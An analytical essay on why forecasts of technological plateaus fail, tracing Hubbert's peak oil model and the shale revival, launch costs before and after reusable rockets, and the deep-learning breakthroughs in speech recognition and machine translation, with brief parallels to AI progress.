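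A logistic curve can fit world oil production closely and still be badly wrong. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* fitted the curve to production up to 2016 in two ways, and obtained estimates of 1,740 and 1,922 billion barrels for all the oil that will ever be produced. The second curve matched the record closely but implied that world output had peaked in 2001, when in fact it was still rising in 2016. By then, producers had extracted 1,423 billion barrels and reported another 1,707 billion in proven reserves. Reserve figures are unreliable, but the larger estimate could be right only if about 70% of the reported reserves did not exist.

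Hubbert's own world forecast did no better. It implied a maximum of about 12.5 billion barrels a year, but output passed that level in 1966 and reached 35.2 billion by 2016. The later figures include liquids from natural gas, while Hubbert counted only crude oil, but this explains little of the nearly threefold gap.

### The American peak and its reversal

The US forecast was much more successful. According to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), crude output peaked at 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970, the year Hubbert's higher curve predicted. His forecast of the peak's height was less accurate. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* notes that Hubbert expected 3 billion barrels in the peak year, while producers extracted 3.5 billion. EIA's *United States produces more crude oil than any country, ever* (2024) puts the low point at 5.0 million barrels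 a day in 2008.

Output then rose every year from 2009 to 2015. It passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached 12.3 million barrels a day in 2019. It fell during the pandemic, then reached new records of 12.9 million in 2023, 13.2 million in 2024 and 13.7 million in 2025, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) and its earlier releases. The 2025 figure is 43% above the 1970 record. In November 2026 the agency forecast 13.86 million for that year and 14.3 million for 2027, according to Report.az's *US crude oil output hits record 14.013 million barrels per day* (2026).

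Deming (2023) calculates in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* that output in 2019 was more than 13 times the level implied by Hubbert's lower curve and more than 6 times the level implied by his higher one.

### Getting oil out of shale

In a conventional field, oil has seeped out of the rock where it formed and collected in porous rock beneath a layer that traps it, so it flows easily into a vertical well. Much other oil never left the rock where it formed, often shale, because the pores are too small and poorly connected. Producers knew for decades that this oil was there but couldn't extract it at a profit.

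Horizontal drilling gives a well more contact with this rock. A vertical well passes through only the thickness of the oil-bearing shale, which might be 50 metres. A well that turns sideways and runs through the same layer for 3 kilometres touches 60 times as much. In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a crew then pumps water, sand and chemicals into the well at a pressure high enough to crack the rock. The sand holds the cracks open when the pressure drops, and oil flows through them to the well.

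Neither technique was new. Companies had fractured wells commercially since 1949, and Hubbert co-wrote an influential paper on the mechanics of fracturing in 1957. But it took decades to make the combination cheap enough to use on thousands of wells. A Texas company, Mitchell Energy, made fracturing profitable in shale gas in the late 1990s, and oil producers adapted the methods during the following decade.

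High prices gave shale producers a reason to drill and the money to do it. Oil sold for around $20 a barrel in most of the 1990s, averaged about $100 in 2008, and mostly stayed between $80 and $100 from 2010 to 2014. Shale needs high prices more than most older fields do. Executives surveyed in March 2026 said that new wells in the Permian, the largest US shale region, break even at an average of $69 a barrel in one of its two main basins and $63 in the other.

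A shale well's output also drops steeply in its first years, so companies must keep drilling to maintain production, and production responds fairly quickly to changes in the oil price. US output fell in 2016 after the price more than halved, a dip that is missing from EIA's 2024 summary.

The agency's forecasts show how far price can move an expected peak. In February 2026 it expected US output to decline to 13.32 million barrels a day in 2027, as Rigzone's *EIA Still Sees USA Oil Output Falling Next Year* (2026) reported. Nine months later it expected a record 14.3 million. The average oil price had risen from $65 in 2025 to $84 in the first eight months of 2026, while the geology hadn't changed. By July the agency expected growth, which it attributed to higher prices and more productive shale wells, according to JPT's *US crude output hits new high in 2025* (2026).

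### What the forecast got right

Deming considers peak oil theory effectively falsified, but he acknowledges that US output declined for 38 years as Hubbert had predicted, and few forecasts of any technology have held for so long. An oil company that planned in 1970 for falling US production outside Alaska and Hawaii would have been right for most of its employees' careers.

Hubbert's estimate of total production also looks better when the comparison covers the same oil. By 2021 American producers had extracted 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than his higher figure. That includes oil from Alaska, which was not yet a state in 1956 and which his estimate excluded. Alaska and shale had each contributed very roughly 20 billion barrels by 2021. Without them the total is about 200 billion, close to his higher figure, though it still includes deep-water fields that nobody could have developed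 in the 1950s, and the older fields are still producing.

Hubbert's supporters also have an explanation for why the method suited the lower 48 states. Oil & Gas Journal's *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* points out that companies explored the region in one continuous cycle across many basins. Discoveries peaked in the late 1930s, and production peaked around 1970. A single bell curve does not fit regions where exploration comes in separate bursts.

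In *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, Sterman and Richardson (1983) tested the method on a simulated world whose true oil total they knew. It could give an accurate estimate as early as twenty years before the global peak, while the rival method, which infers undiscovered oil from similar geology elsewhere, produced overestimates. This is reasonable evidence that the method can measure depletion, but the experiment tested it only against the kinds of change built into the simulation.

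The remaining defence is that shale is a different resource, so its success doesn't count against a forecast about conventional oil. This is correct as a reading of Hubbert, but it doesn't work as a defence of peak oil in general. Hubbert's 1956 survey did list about 1,000 billion barrels of American "oil shale" separately, but that is rock containing a solid that producers must heat to turn into oil, and the new output doesn't come from it. Refineries buy shale oil as crude oil, and if every new source counts as a different resource, no amount of new production could refute a general forecast of peak oil.

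In *Texas and US Lower 48 oil production as a model* (Resilience, 2006), the petroleum geologist Jeffrey Brown and a co-author used the straight-line method to estimate that the world had produced 48% of the oil it ever would, close to the share at which production in the lower 48 states had peaked. They predicted that unconventional oil would slow the decline in world output but not reverse it. American output began to recover three years later, and world output kept rising.

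### Price, technique and the meaning of "recoverable"

Economists had objected to treating recoverable oil as a fixed total long before shale. In 1933 Erich Zimmermann argued that whether a substance is a resource depends on what people want and are able to do. Richard Gonzalez applied this point to Hubbert's forecast in 1957, writing that estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low because of better techniques and new discoveries. The amount of oil in the ground is fixed, but people can recover more of it when the price rises or extraction becomes cheaper.

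Hubbert's estimates already depended on extraction technology, because he counted only oil "capable of being extracted by present techniques", which was about a third of what lay underground. His estimate of 150 billion barrels therefore implied about 450 billion in the ground, and recovering 44% of that instead of 33% would have added 50 billion, the entire difference between his two curves. He had just raised an earlier estimate for American land from 110 to 130 billion barrels, partly because recovery had improved. He expected further improvements to come too slowly to delay the peak by much, and he was right about the conventional fields of his day.

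Critics complained that his analysis left out price. One of his supporters replied in Oil & Gas Journal's *World's oil production peak reckoned in near future* that high prices let the industry take larger steps along the straight line, but that success still depended on how much oil remained undiscovered. The disagreement is therefore about whether price and technique move producers along a fixed line or change the line. The line held for the first decades after 1970. American oil prices rose several-fold in the 1970s, but production resumed its decline after new Alaskan oil allowed a brief recovery. Shale then changed the line by opening up rock that had contributed almost nothing to the earlier data.

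Hubbert had seen a smaller version of this in Illinois. After 1905, companies there used surface geology to find oil, and production rose and then fell. From 1937 they used seismographs, which detect buried structures from reflected vibrations, and production reached a second peak about four times as high as the first. Deming's best argument is that Hubbert knew this history, and even expected a third cycle in Illinois, but gave no good reason why the whole country should have only one. Hubbert's example of a single cycle was Ohio, where output had peaked in the 1890s, but the state produced more oil in 2019 than it had at that peak.

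A completed bell curve doesn't prove depletion either. Deming cites Pennsylvania's anthracite, a hard coal whose production rose and fell almost symmetrically. Production fell because customers switched to other fuels, and plenty of the coal is still in the ground.

Hubbert's critics were right that oil resources could grow, but they could not predict when production would recover. The geologist Vincent McKelvey, Hubbert's main opponent and later head of the US Geological Survey, wrote in 1959 that ingenuity could increase resources "to an unpredictable extent", which would have been useless for forecasting output in 1985. No one can yet say where shale production will peak either. According to Anas Alhajji's Substack newsletter, the economist Douglas Reynolds fitted a Hubbert curve to shale production and estimated a total of 40 to 50 billion barrels. But a straight line fitted the data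 up to 2019 almost as well, and Reynolds called the tests inconclusive.

A ceiling fitted to past data holds only for the methods and prices that produced the data. Estimates of when AI developers will run out of training data are conditional in the same way, since they depend on which data developers can use and what they will pay for it. Such a ceiling can still limit output for a long time. American oil output took 48 years to pass its 1970 peak, even though the shale was there and engineers already knew how to fracture rock.

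## Launch costs before and after reusable rockets

Like fracking, the reusable rocket was an old idea that took decades to succeed. The cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit fell steeply in the 1960s, then hardly changed for twenty to forty years, depending on the dataset, and has since fallen again.

*The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) compares rockets by launch cost per kilogram of maximum payload, in 2018 dollars. America's Vanguard, which dates from 1957, cost about $895,000 a kilogram, and the Saturn V moon rocket about $5,200. Rockets introduced between 1970 and 2000 averaged $18,500, and the Space Shuttle cost $61,700. SpaceX's Falcon 9, which first flew in 2010, cost $2,700.

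Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, averaged over 4,405 launches instead, which gives more weight to rockets that flew often. In 2024 dollars, their average fell from $87,000 in 1960 to about $20,000 in the early 1970s, stayed near that level until the early 1990s, and reached $3,868 by 2025. Each doubling of the total payload launched cut the cost by about 17% during the Cold War and 44% afterwards, so extrapolating the Cold War rate in 1989 would have produced a far too pessimistic forecast.

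### Price, cost and programme average

The size of the fall depends on what "cost" means. It can be the price a customer pays, the provider's cost for one more flight, or the programme average, which divides all spending, including development, by the number of flights. People have put the cost of a Shuttle launch at $500 million, $750 million (a $3 billion annual budget divided by four flights) and $1.5 billion (the programme average). Jones used the $1.5 billion programme average for the Shuttle but an advertised price of $62 million for the Falcon 9. The first four rows of the table use his figures.

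| Before (per kilogram) | After (per kilogram) | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, programme average: $61,700 | Falcon 9, advertised price: $2,700 | 23-fold |
| Average rocket introduced 1970–2000: $18,500 | Falcon 9, advertised price: $2,700 | 7-fold |
| Shuttle cargo to the International Space Station: $105,800 | Falcon 9 with Dragon capsule: $25,000 | 4-fold |
| Saturn V: $5,200 | Falcon 9, advertised price: $2,700 | 2-fold |
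| World average, early 1970s: about $20,000 | World average, 2025: $3,868 | 5-fold |

The Falcon 9 figure is also too low. Jones divided the advertised price by 22.8 tonnes, but that price was for a launch after which SpaceX recovers the booster (the first stage). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a capacity of about 23 tonnes only for a rocket that the company throws away. With recovery the limit is about 17.5 tonnes, which raises the price to about $3,500 a kilogram. Most launches carry less than 17.5 tonnes, partly because some satellites go to higher orbits. By March 2026 SpaceX had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit in about 650 launches, an average of 11.4 tonnes each.

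The world average seems to have the same flaw. Terzi and Nicoli count what rockets could have carried. The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* gives that total as 4,900 tonnes for 2025, roughly 80% of it from SpaceX. Counting each of SpaceX's 165 launches that year as 22.8 tonnes produces about the same share, but a Falcon 9 can't lift that much if its booster is to return.

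### Why costs stalled

A rocket has to carry the propellant it will burn later. The rocket equation gives the speed it can gain:

Δv = v · ln(m0/m1)

Here v is the speed of the exhaust, m0 is the rocket's mass at lift-off and m1 is its mass once the propellant is gone. Reaching low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning kerosene with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3.3 km/s, so m0/m1 must be about 17, and 94% of the rocket has to be propellant. If tanks and engines weigh 5% of the total, less than 1% is left for payload, and if they weigh 6%, the rocket can't reach orbit even with no payload. Real rockets drop empty stages on the way, which lets a Falcon 9 carry about 4% of its lift-off weight. Margins are still thin, so engineers spent heavily on saving weight and on testing fragile parts.

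The difficulty of launching, which the rocket equation explains, doesn't account for a cost of $18,500 a kilogram. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in 2011 that the propellant for a Falcon 9 cost about $200,000, which is roughly $9 per kilogram of payload. Nearly all the rest of a launch's cost is for hardware and people. Russia's Proton, which first flew in 1965, cost $4,100 a kilogram by Jones's figures, though the state may have subsidised it.

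Providers threw away an entire rocket on every flight. There were only about 25 to 35 commercial launches a year worldwide, so each provider had to cover the cost of its factory and launch site from a handful of flights. The high cost per launch in turn kept the number of launches low. It also made satellites more expensive, because their builders paid a lot to save weight, and the owner of a satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars cared more about reliability than about a cheaper launch.

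Government contracts also raised launch costs. They often repaid a contractor's costs and added a fee, which gave the contractor little reason to spend less. NASA used a cost model to estimate that developing the Falcon 9 this way would have cost $1,383 million. SpaceX spent about $443 million under a fixed-price approach.

Jones considers lack of competition the fundamental cause of the plateau and points to United Launch Alliance's monopoly. The monopoly can't explain most of the plateau, because Boeing and Lockheed Martin didn't form the alliance until 2006. Terzi and Nicoli's decomposition is better evidence of weak incentives. Before 1995, costs within each family of rockets rose, and the whole decline in the average cost came from a shift towards cheaper families.

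### The Shuttle

NASA built the Space Shuttle to end the stall in launch costs. It reused the winged orbiter, its main engines, and the casings of the two solid-fuel boosters, and discarded only the large external tank. Early plans assumed around 50 flights a year. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and never more than nine times in one year.

Between Shuttle flights, technicians had to inspect thousands of heat-shield tiles and overhaul the engines. Launch operations needed about 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants, and NASA had to pay them no matter how rarely the Shuttle flew. The low flight rate therefore made each flight much more expensive. A $3 billion annual budget spread over four flights came to $750 million each. Spread over 50, it would have come to $60 million, close to the price of a Falcon 9, though the same budget could not have covered 50 flights because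 each one needed a new tank and another overhaul. The design was also inefficient for cargo. An empty orbiter weighed about 78 tonnes and carried at most 27.5, so about three quarters of the mass that reached orbit was the vehicle. Every flight also carried a crew, even when the job was to deliver a satellite.

Someone who studied this record could reasonably have concluded that reuse doesn't save money. As late as 2018, Jones wrote that reuse had not yet cut launch costs and had probably raised the Shuttle's. He was also right about the Falcon 9, whose low price dates from 2010, five years before SpaceX first landed a booster and seven before it reflew one. SpaceX achieved the early savings by making most parts in-house, using nine identical engines on the booster, and employing fewer people.

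### How reusing a booster saves money

SpaceX recovers the Falcon 9's booster and discards the smaller upper stage. A simple formula for the cost is

cost per kilogram = (B/n + R + U) / m

where B is the cost of building a booster, n is the number of flights it makes, R is refurbishment per flight, U is the upper stage and anything else used up on each flight, and m is the payload.

SpaceX doesn't publish these costs, so we assume B is $35 million and U is $15 million. A booster that flies once needs no refurbishment and lifts 22.8 tonnes, while a reused one lifts 17.5 tonnes because it carries landing legs and has to save propellant for the descent. If refurbishment costs $1 million per flight and the booster flies ten times, the cost is ($3.5 million + $1 million + $15 million) / 17,500 kg, or about $1,110 a kilogram.

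| Flights per booster | Refurbishment at $1 million | Refurbishment at $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (thrown away) | $2,190 | $2,190 |
| 10 | $1,110 | $1,910 |
| 20 | $1,010 | $1,810 |

The right-hand column is closer to SpaceX's first attempt, when its president said that refurbishment had cost "substantially less than half" as much as a new booster. On these assumptions, if refurbishment cost more than about $23 million, or two thirds of a new booster, reuse would never be worthwhile, however many times the booster flew. *SpaceX files for the largest IPO*, from the investor newsletter longyield, now puts refurbishment at about $250,000 and the total cost of an extra launch at under $28 million, but these are an outsider's estimates.

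The savings from reuse also shrink quickly. Flying a booster twenty times instead of ten saves only 9%, because the upper stage already accounts for most of the cost. Even if a booster lasted forever, the cost would stay above $900 a kilogram. Lowering it further requires reusing the upper stage too, which SpaceX's larger rocket, Starship, is designed to do.

Launch volume matters most for recovering the cost of developing reuse, which the formula leaves out. SpaceX had spent about $1 billion on it by 2017, according to Akarinohon's *Space launch market competition*. In the example, ten flights per booster save about $30 million a launch, so the company needs 33 launches to earn the money back. That takes more than six years at five launches a year, but about ten weeks at SpaceX's 2025 rate. Alain Charmeau, then head of Europe's ArianeGroup, told Der Spiegel in 2018 that with ten launches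 a year and a rocket that flew ten times, his factory would have only one rocket to build each year.

### Who has kept the savings

SpaceX solved the volume problem by becoming its own largest customer. About 123 of its 165 launches in 2025 carried satellites for Starlink, its internet service. By March 2026 the company had used a previously flown rocket on more than 540 launches and had reflown one booster 34 times.

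Other customers have gained much less from reuse. The advertised price of a Falcon 9 rose from $62 million in 2018 to about $74 million in 2026, but after inflation it fell by less than 10%. If the newsletter's estimate is right, that price is more than two and a half times what a launch costs SpaceX. Someone who tracked only the price would see a plateau since 2018, although SpaceX's cost has probably fallen a lot.

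*Counting Stars and Costs* (Kim, 2024) examines what NASA paid for commercial launches. Apart from the one-time saving from replacing the Shuttle, it finds no continuing decline in costs of the kind competition should bring. According to Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025), NASA's costs rose by nearly 3% a year after inflation from the mid-1990s, with no improvement after 2016. At that rate, costs more than double over 28 years. Kim blames limited competition and NASA's need for launches whatever the price. NASA is an unusually demanding customer, so its experience may not be typical.

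SpaceX's accounts don't show the true cost either. Its space division lost $657 million in 2025 on revenue of $4.1 billion, after spending $3.0 billion on Starship research. But the blog Live in the Future points out that the company records no revenue for Starlink launches and adds their cost to the value of the satellites.

### Starship in 2026

Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth test flight. It released 26 Starlink satellites, though one engine shut down early and SpaceX cut the mission from ten hours to three, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *SpaceX place Starship d'Elon Musk en orbite pour la première fois* (2026). A second orbital flight on 13 November released another 26. Its booster was supposed to return for reuse but diverted to the Gulf of Mexico and exploded there, according to UA.News' *Starship launches 26 Starlink V3 satellites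 into orbit*. SpaceX had reflown boosters of earlier versions, but none of the current version.

The company designed this version to carry 100 tonnes, or up to 60 of the new satellites. It aims eventually to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from the historical average of $18,500 a kilogram, to $185 or less. Terzi and Nicoli cite an initial estimate of about $1,000, but that assumes full reuse from the start. Musk's forecasts also warrant caution. In 2016 he expected the cost to fall to $10 a pound ($22 a kilogram) by 2025, but the world average in 2025 was about 175 times as high.

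Low costs will again depend on many flights. SpaceX spent $5.8 billion on Starship research from the start of 2024 to March 2026. That adds about $580 per kilogram if spread over 100 full flights, or $58 if spread over 1,000.

### What the plateau was made of

Launch costs stayed high mainly because of how governments bought rockets and how few they bought. The main idea behind the second fall in costs, landing rockets so they could be reused, was decades old, as was the main idea behind some other restarts, such as speech recognition. McDonnell Douglas landed a small test rocket, the DC-X, upright in 1993, twenty-two years before SpaceX landed a booster from an orbital flight. SpaceX's rivals could buy the same improved computers that helped it steer its boosters, yet the next company to land an orbital booster, Blue Origin, did so only in November 2025. SpaceX had a reason to cut its own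 costs because it sold launches at fixed prices, and it later had enough launches of its own to repay the investment.

AI developers currently face strong competition and have an enormous number of users, so a plateau of this kind looks unlikely while both last. It would become more likely if one firm came to dominate, or if trying a new approach became so expensive that developers could afford only a few attempts. Performance could then stay flat for years even though a better method was already known, as launch costs did while the Shuttle was flying.

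## Speech recognition and machine translation before and after deep learning

AI research also has examples of an old method that took decades to succeed. Researchers tried neural networks, which consist of many simple units with adjustable connections, on speech recognition in the 1980s and on translation in the 1990s, but other methods worked better. In the 2010s, deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, became the dominant method in both fields within a few years.

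Speech researchers measure progress by word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substitutes, drops and inserts, and N is the number of words spoken. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the system writes "the cat sat on a mat", the error rate is 1/6, or 17%.

Translation researchers have mostly used BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human translation:

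BLEU = 100 · B · (p1 · p2 · p3 · p4)^(1/4)

where p1 is the share of the output's words that also occur in the human version, p2 to p4 are the same for sequences of two to four words, and B is a penalty for output that is too short. If the two cat sentences are the human version and the output, the shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and BLEU is 54. One changed word costs almost half the score, and a good translation with different wording would lose more. BLEU is therefore useful mainly for comparing systems on the same test.

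### Hidden Markov models and Gaussian mixtures

Until about 2010, a speech recogniser searched for the sequence of words W that maximised P(A | W) · P(W), where A is the recorded sound. A language model estimated P(W), the probability of the word sequence, from counts of short word sequences in text.

P(A | W) came from an acoustic model with two parts. The first, a hidden Markov model, treated each speech sound as a chain of states, usually three. Every ten milliseconds the system took a short slice of sound, reduced it to a few dozen numbers, and either stayed in the same state or moved to the next one. This let it handle different speaking speeds. The second part, a Gaussian mixture, estimated how likely those numbers were in each state by adding up many bell curves. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes one such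 system with 9,304 states and 40 bell curves for each.

Engineers had refined these mixtures for decades, but the mixtures still had two weaknesses. Each bell curve learned from only a small fraction of the data. The mixtures also worked best when their inputs were nearly independent, so they gained little from neighbouring slices of sound, which are very similar.

### How far speech recognition had stalled

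The US standards agency NIST ran regular speech recognition tests from the late 1980s. A chart of the results, reproduced by the intelligence research agency IARPA (2011), starts with tests on sentences read aloud from a 1,000-word vocabulary, followed later by tests on news broadcasts and telephone conversations. It shows human transcription error at 2–4%.

Conversations were much harder to recognize than read speech. The best system in NIST's 2000 test, from Cambridge University, had an error rate of 19.3% on Switchboard, a set of calls between strangers about an assigned topic. A strong Gaussian-mixture system that Hinton and colleagues used for comparison twelve years later still had an error rate of 17.1% on the same recordings, a relative improvement of about 1% a year.

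However, NIST last tested English telephone conversations in 2004, and a large US government research programme on the problem ended around then. Some of the flatness may therefore reflect reduced effort, as in Christensen's disk-drive firms.

In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner pronounced speech recognition dead in *Rest in Peas*, writing that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" and that funding had then stopped. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* repeated the argument, adding that accuracy had topped out at 80% and that more data or computing power made no difference. A reader commented that language researchers disputed the 80% figure, but the better figures he quoted were for programs that analyse grammar rather than recognise speech. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* accepted the plateau but disputed its importance, replying that nobody calls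 aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't exceed 1,000 miles an hour.

The following month George Dahl, a University of Toronto student, joined Microsoft as an intern to work on deep networks for speech, according to Microsoft Research's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*. In 2009, deep networks had already matched or beaten the best published results on TIMIT, a small test of recognising individual speech sounds. Before Fortner wrote, specialists therefore had some evidence that progress was restarting, but it didn't show in the error rates outsiders followed.

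### The results of 2011 and 2012

Microsoft kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network. The network took in 11 neighbouring slices of sound, passed them through seven layers of 2,048 units, and estimated the probability of each of the model's 9,304 states. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reports that the error rate on telephone conversations from NIST's 2003 test fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third.

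Hinton and colleagues collected results from Microsoft, Google and IBM. The figures below are word error rates, except those for Bing, which are the share of sentences with an error.

| Test | Hours of speech used to train the network | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations, 2003 test | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Switchboard, 2000 test | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
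| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The gains varied partly because some of the older systems were much better tuned. The one-third reduction in errors was measured against a fairly simple system. Compared with the strong system that had reached an error rate of 17.1% on Switchboard, the network's 16.1% was an improvement of only 6%. But that system needed several rounds of processing and 2,000 hours of training speech, more than six times as much as the network used.

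The same comparison suggests that data and computing power also helped the older method. Gaussian mixtures had an error rate of 18.6% on the 2003 test with 2,000 hours and the extra processing, compared with 27.4% for the simpler version, though this improvement took much more data and computing power.

Seide (2013) reported an error reduction of over 40% on Switchboard in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* and called it "arguably the largest gain" from a single technology in the field. Hinton and colleagues credited the largest gain to the algorithm that, nearly four decades earlier, first made it possible to train hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures.

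### Microsoft's claim of human parity

Five years later Microsoft announced that its system transcribed conversations as well as people did. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured human performance by slipping the test recordings into the weekly work of a commercial transcription firm. The professionals had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%. The difference on Switchboard was about 20 words in 21,000.

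IBM checked the claim with a different procedure. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three selected transcribers listen to the recordings several times and a fourth check their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, which consists of calls between friends. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so it made about 50% more errors than the best transcriber on CallHome.

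Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the standard training data. Recognisers can memorise how particular people talk, which would explain why machines did so much worse than people on CallHome.

Microsoft compared its system with ordinary professionals doing routine work, while IBM compared its system with people trying hard to be accurate. Microsoft's comparison is reasonable for a customer choosing between software and a transcription service. But the broader claim that machines had matched humans at transcribing conversational speech was premature.

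The Switchboard benchmark soon stopped being informative. By 2022 the record word error rate was 4.3%. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) lowered that to 2.3% by correcting the reference transcripts and changing the scoring rules, so almost half of the "errors" were not clearly recognition mistakes.

Researchers have since moved to broader tests. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on 12 datasets. According to *Position* (2026), the leaderboard was a response to saturated tests of short English recordings. Nvidia's Canary-Qwen led the leaderboard's English ranking in July 2025 with an average error rate of 5.6%.

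### Phrase-based translation

Machine translation had already been through one long plateau. Early systems relied on dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, and in 1966 a critical report to the US government ended most American funding. Around 1990, IBM researchers instead began estimating translation probabilities from large collections of translated text.

The phrase-based systems that dominated from about 2003 extended this idea. A program learned from millions of sentence pairs how often each short phrase in one language corresponded to each phrase in the other. To translate a sentence, it cut the sentence into phrases, replaced each one, and tried different orders. It then chose the candidate with the highest score:

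score = λ1·h1 + λ2·h2 + … + λn·hn

The h terms included the log-probability of the phrase translations, the log-probability of the result under a language model, and a penalty for reordering phrases. Engineers tuned the weights λ to maximise BLEU. Since the language model covered only about five words at a time, these systems often mistranslated words that depended on something further back in the sentence, such as a German verb at the end of a clause.

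Machine translation improved slowly as the amount of text grew. Google engineers reported in 2007 that each doubling of the language model's training text added roughly half a BLEU point for news text and only about 0.15 points for ordinary web text. At half a point per doubling, gaining five more points would require about a thousand times as much text.

Rico Sennrich, then at the University of Edinburgh, charted the scores of English-to-German translation systems on one fixed test. Edinburgh's phrase-based system scored 20.3 in 2013 and 21.5 in 2016. A neural system from Montreal scored only 18.9 in 2015, but Edinburgh's neural system scored 24.7 in 2016.

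### Encoders, attention and the Transformer

Two groups published the basic design of these neural systems in 2014: Cho and colleagues in Montreal, and Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google. One network, the encoder, reads a sentence and compresses it into a fixed-length list of numbers. Another, the decoder, writes the translation from that list one word at a time. A combination of five of Google's networks scored 34.8 on English-to-French translation, compared with 33.3 for a standard phrase-based system, though the best system of any kind scored 37.0.

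A list of fixed length is a poor way to store a long sentence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio therefore kept a separate list h for each word of the original and let the decoder calculate a weighted average before writing each new word:

c = α1·h1 + α2·h2 + … + αm·hm

The weights α add up to 1, and the network recalculates them at every step so that it can give more weight to the words that matter most for that step. This mechanism is called attention. With the same training data, it raised the BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8. That was still below the phrase-based system's 33.3, mainly because the network had a limited vocabulary. On sentences without unknown words, a version trained for longer scored slightly higher than the phrase-based system.

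In 2016 Google began replacing its phrase-based service with a much larger network of this kind and reported 60% fewer translation errors on average. The figure came from human ratings of translations of isolated, simple sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64. The new system therefore closed 60% of the gap between the old one and human translators, which is a large improvement but doesn't mean that it got 60% fewer words wrong.

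The Transformer of 2017, also from Google, stopped reading word by word and relied on attention throughout. It could process all the words of a training sentence at once, which suited graphics processors. It scored 28.4 on English to German, compared with 26.3 for a combination of Google's 2016 networks, and needed about an eighth as much computation to train. Today's large language models descend from it and compete with specialised translation systems. In the field's main annual contest in 2024, human judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs.

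The contest's tests have saturated too. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used the subtitle of their report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, to call for harder tests. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced new target languages for 2026, including Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, which have far less training text.

### New ideas and larger inputs

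Hinton and colleagues summarise an experiment that helps to separate the causes of the improvement in speech recognition. Microsoft trained several networks with nearly the same number of parameters on the same 309 hours of speech and tested them on Switchboard. A network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 26.0%, worse than the Gaussian mixtures' 23.6% and consistent with results from the 1990s. Adding neighbouring slices of sound to its input cut the error to 22.4%. Spreading the parameters over seven layers cut it to 17.1%, and smaller changes brought it to 16.1%. More than half of the gain therefore came from depth, and none came from extra data.

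Researchers knew about deep networks in the 1990s but could not train large ones. Graphics processors made training 10 to 100 times as fast, so a ten-day run would have taken between three months and nearly three years on ordinary processors. Earlier growth in computing power had mostly helped the older method, Gaussian mixtures, because engineers could easily divide its training among many ordinary computers and could not do the same with neural networks.

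The new idea in the revival of neural networks for speech recognition was pretraining, in which each layer first learns the structure of the audio without labels for the speech sounds. Pretraining led researchers to try deep networks again. But it lowered the error rate on Switchboard by less than one percentage point, and researchers soon found that carefully chosen initial weights gave much of the same benefit.

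Microsoft's results from 2016 allow a rough breakdown of the later progress on Switchboard. The shares in the table are on a logarithmic scale.

| System | Error rate | Share of the improvement since 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network of 2011, 309 hours of speech | 16.1% | |
| Better network and training methods, 300 hours | 10.0% | 47% |
| The same network with 2,000 hours | 8.6% | 15% |
| Neural language models added | 6.6% | 26% |
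| Several systems combined | 5.8% | 13% |

More recorded speech accounts for only about a sixth of the improvement. The shares depend on the order in which Microsoft made the changes, and the first step also includes a larger language model. Better methods also used much more computation. Xiong and colleagues write that the basic network structures had been known for a long time, and that fast experiments on the full 2,000 hours were critical to their work. Training took one to three weeks on many graphics processors and would otherwise have taken months.

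In translation, new ideas seem to have mattered more. Small neural translators existed in 1997, but attention was new, and it improved translation without extra data. The Transformer beat models that had taken much more computation to train. Its design also made it easier to use more computation, so the later gains from scale depended on that design.

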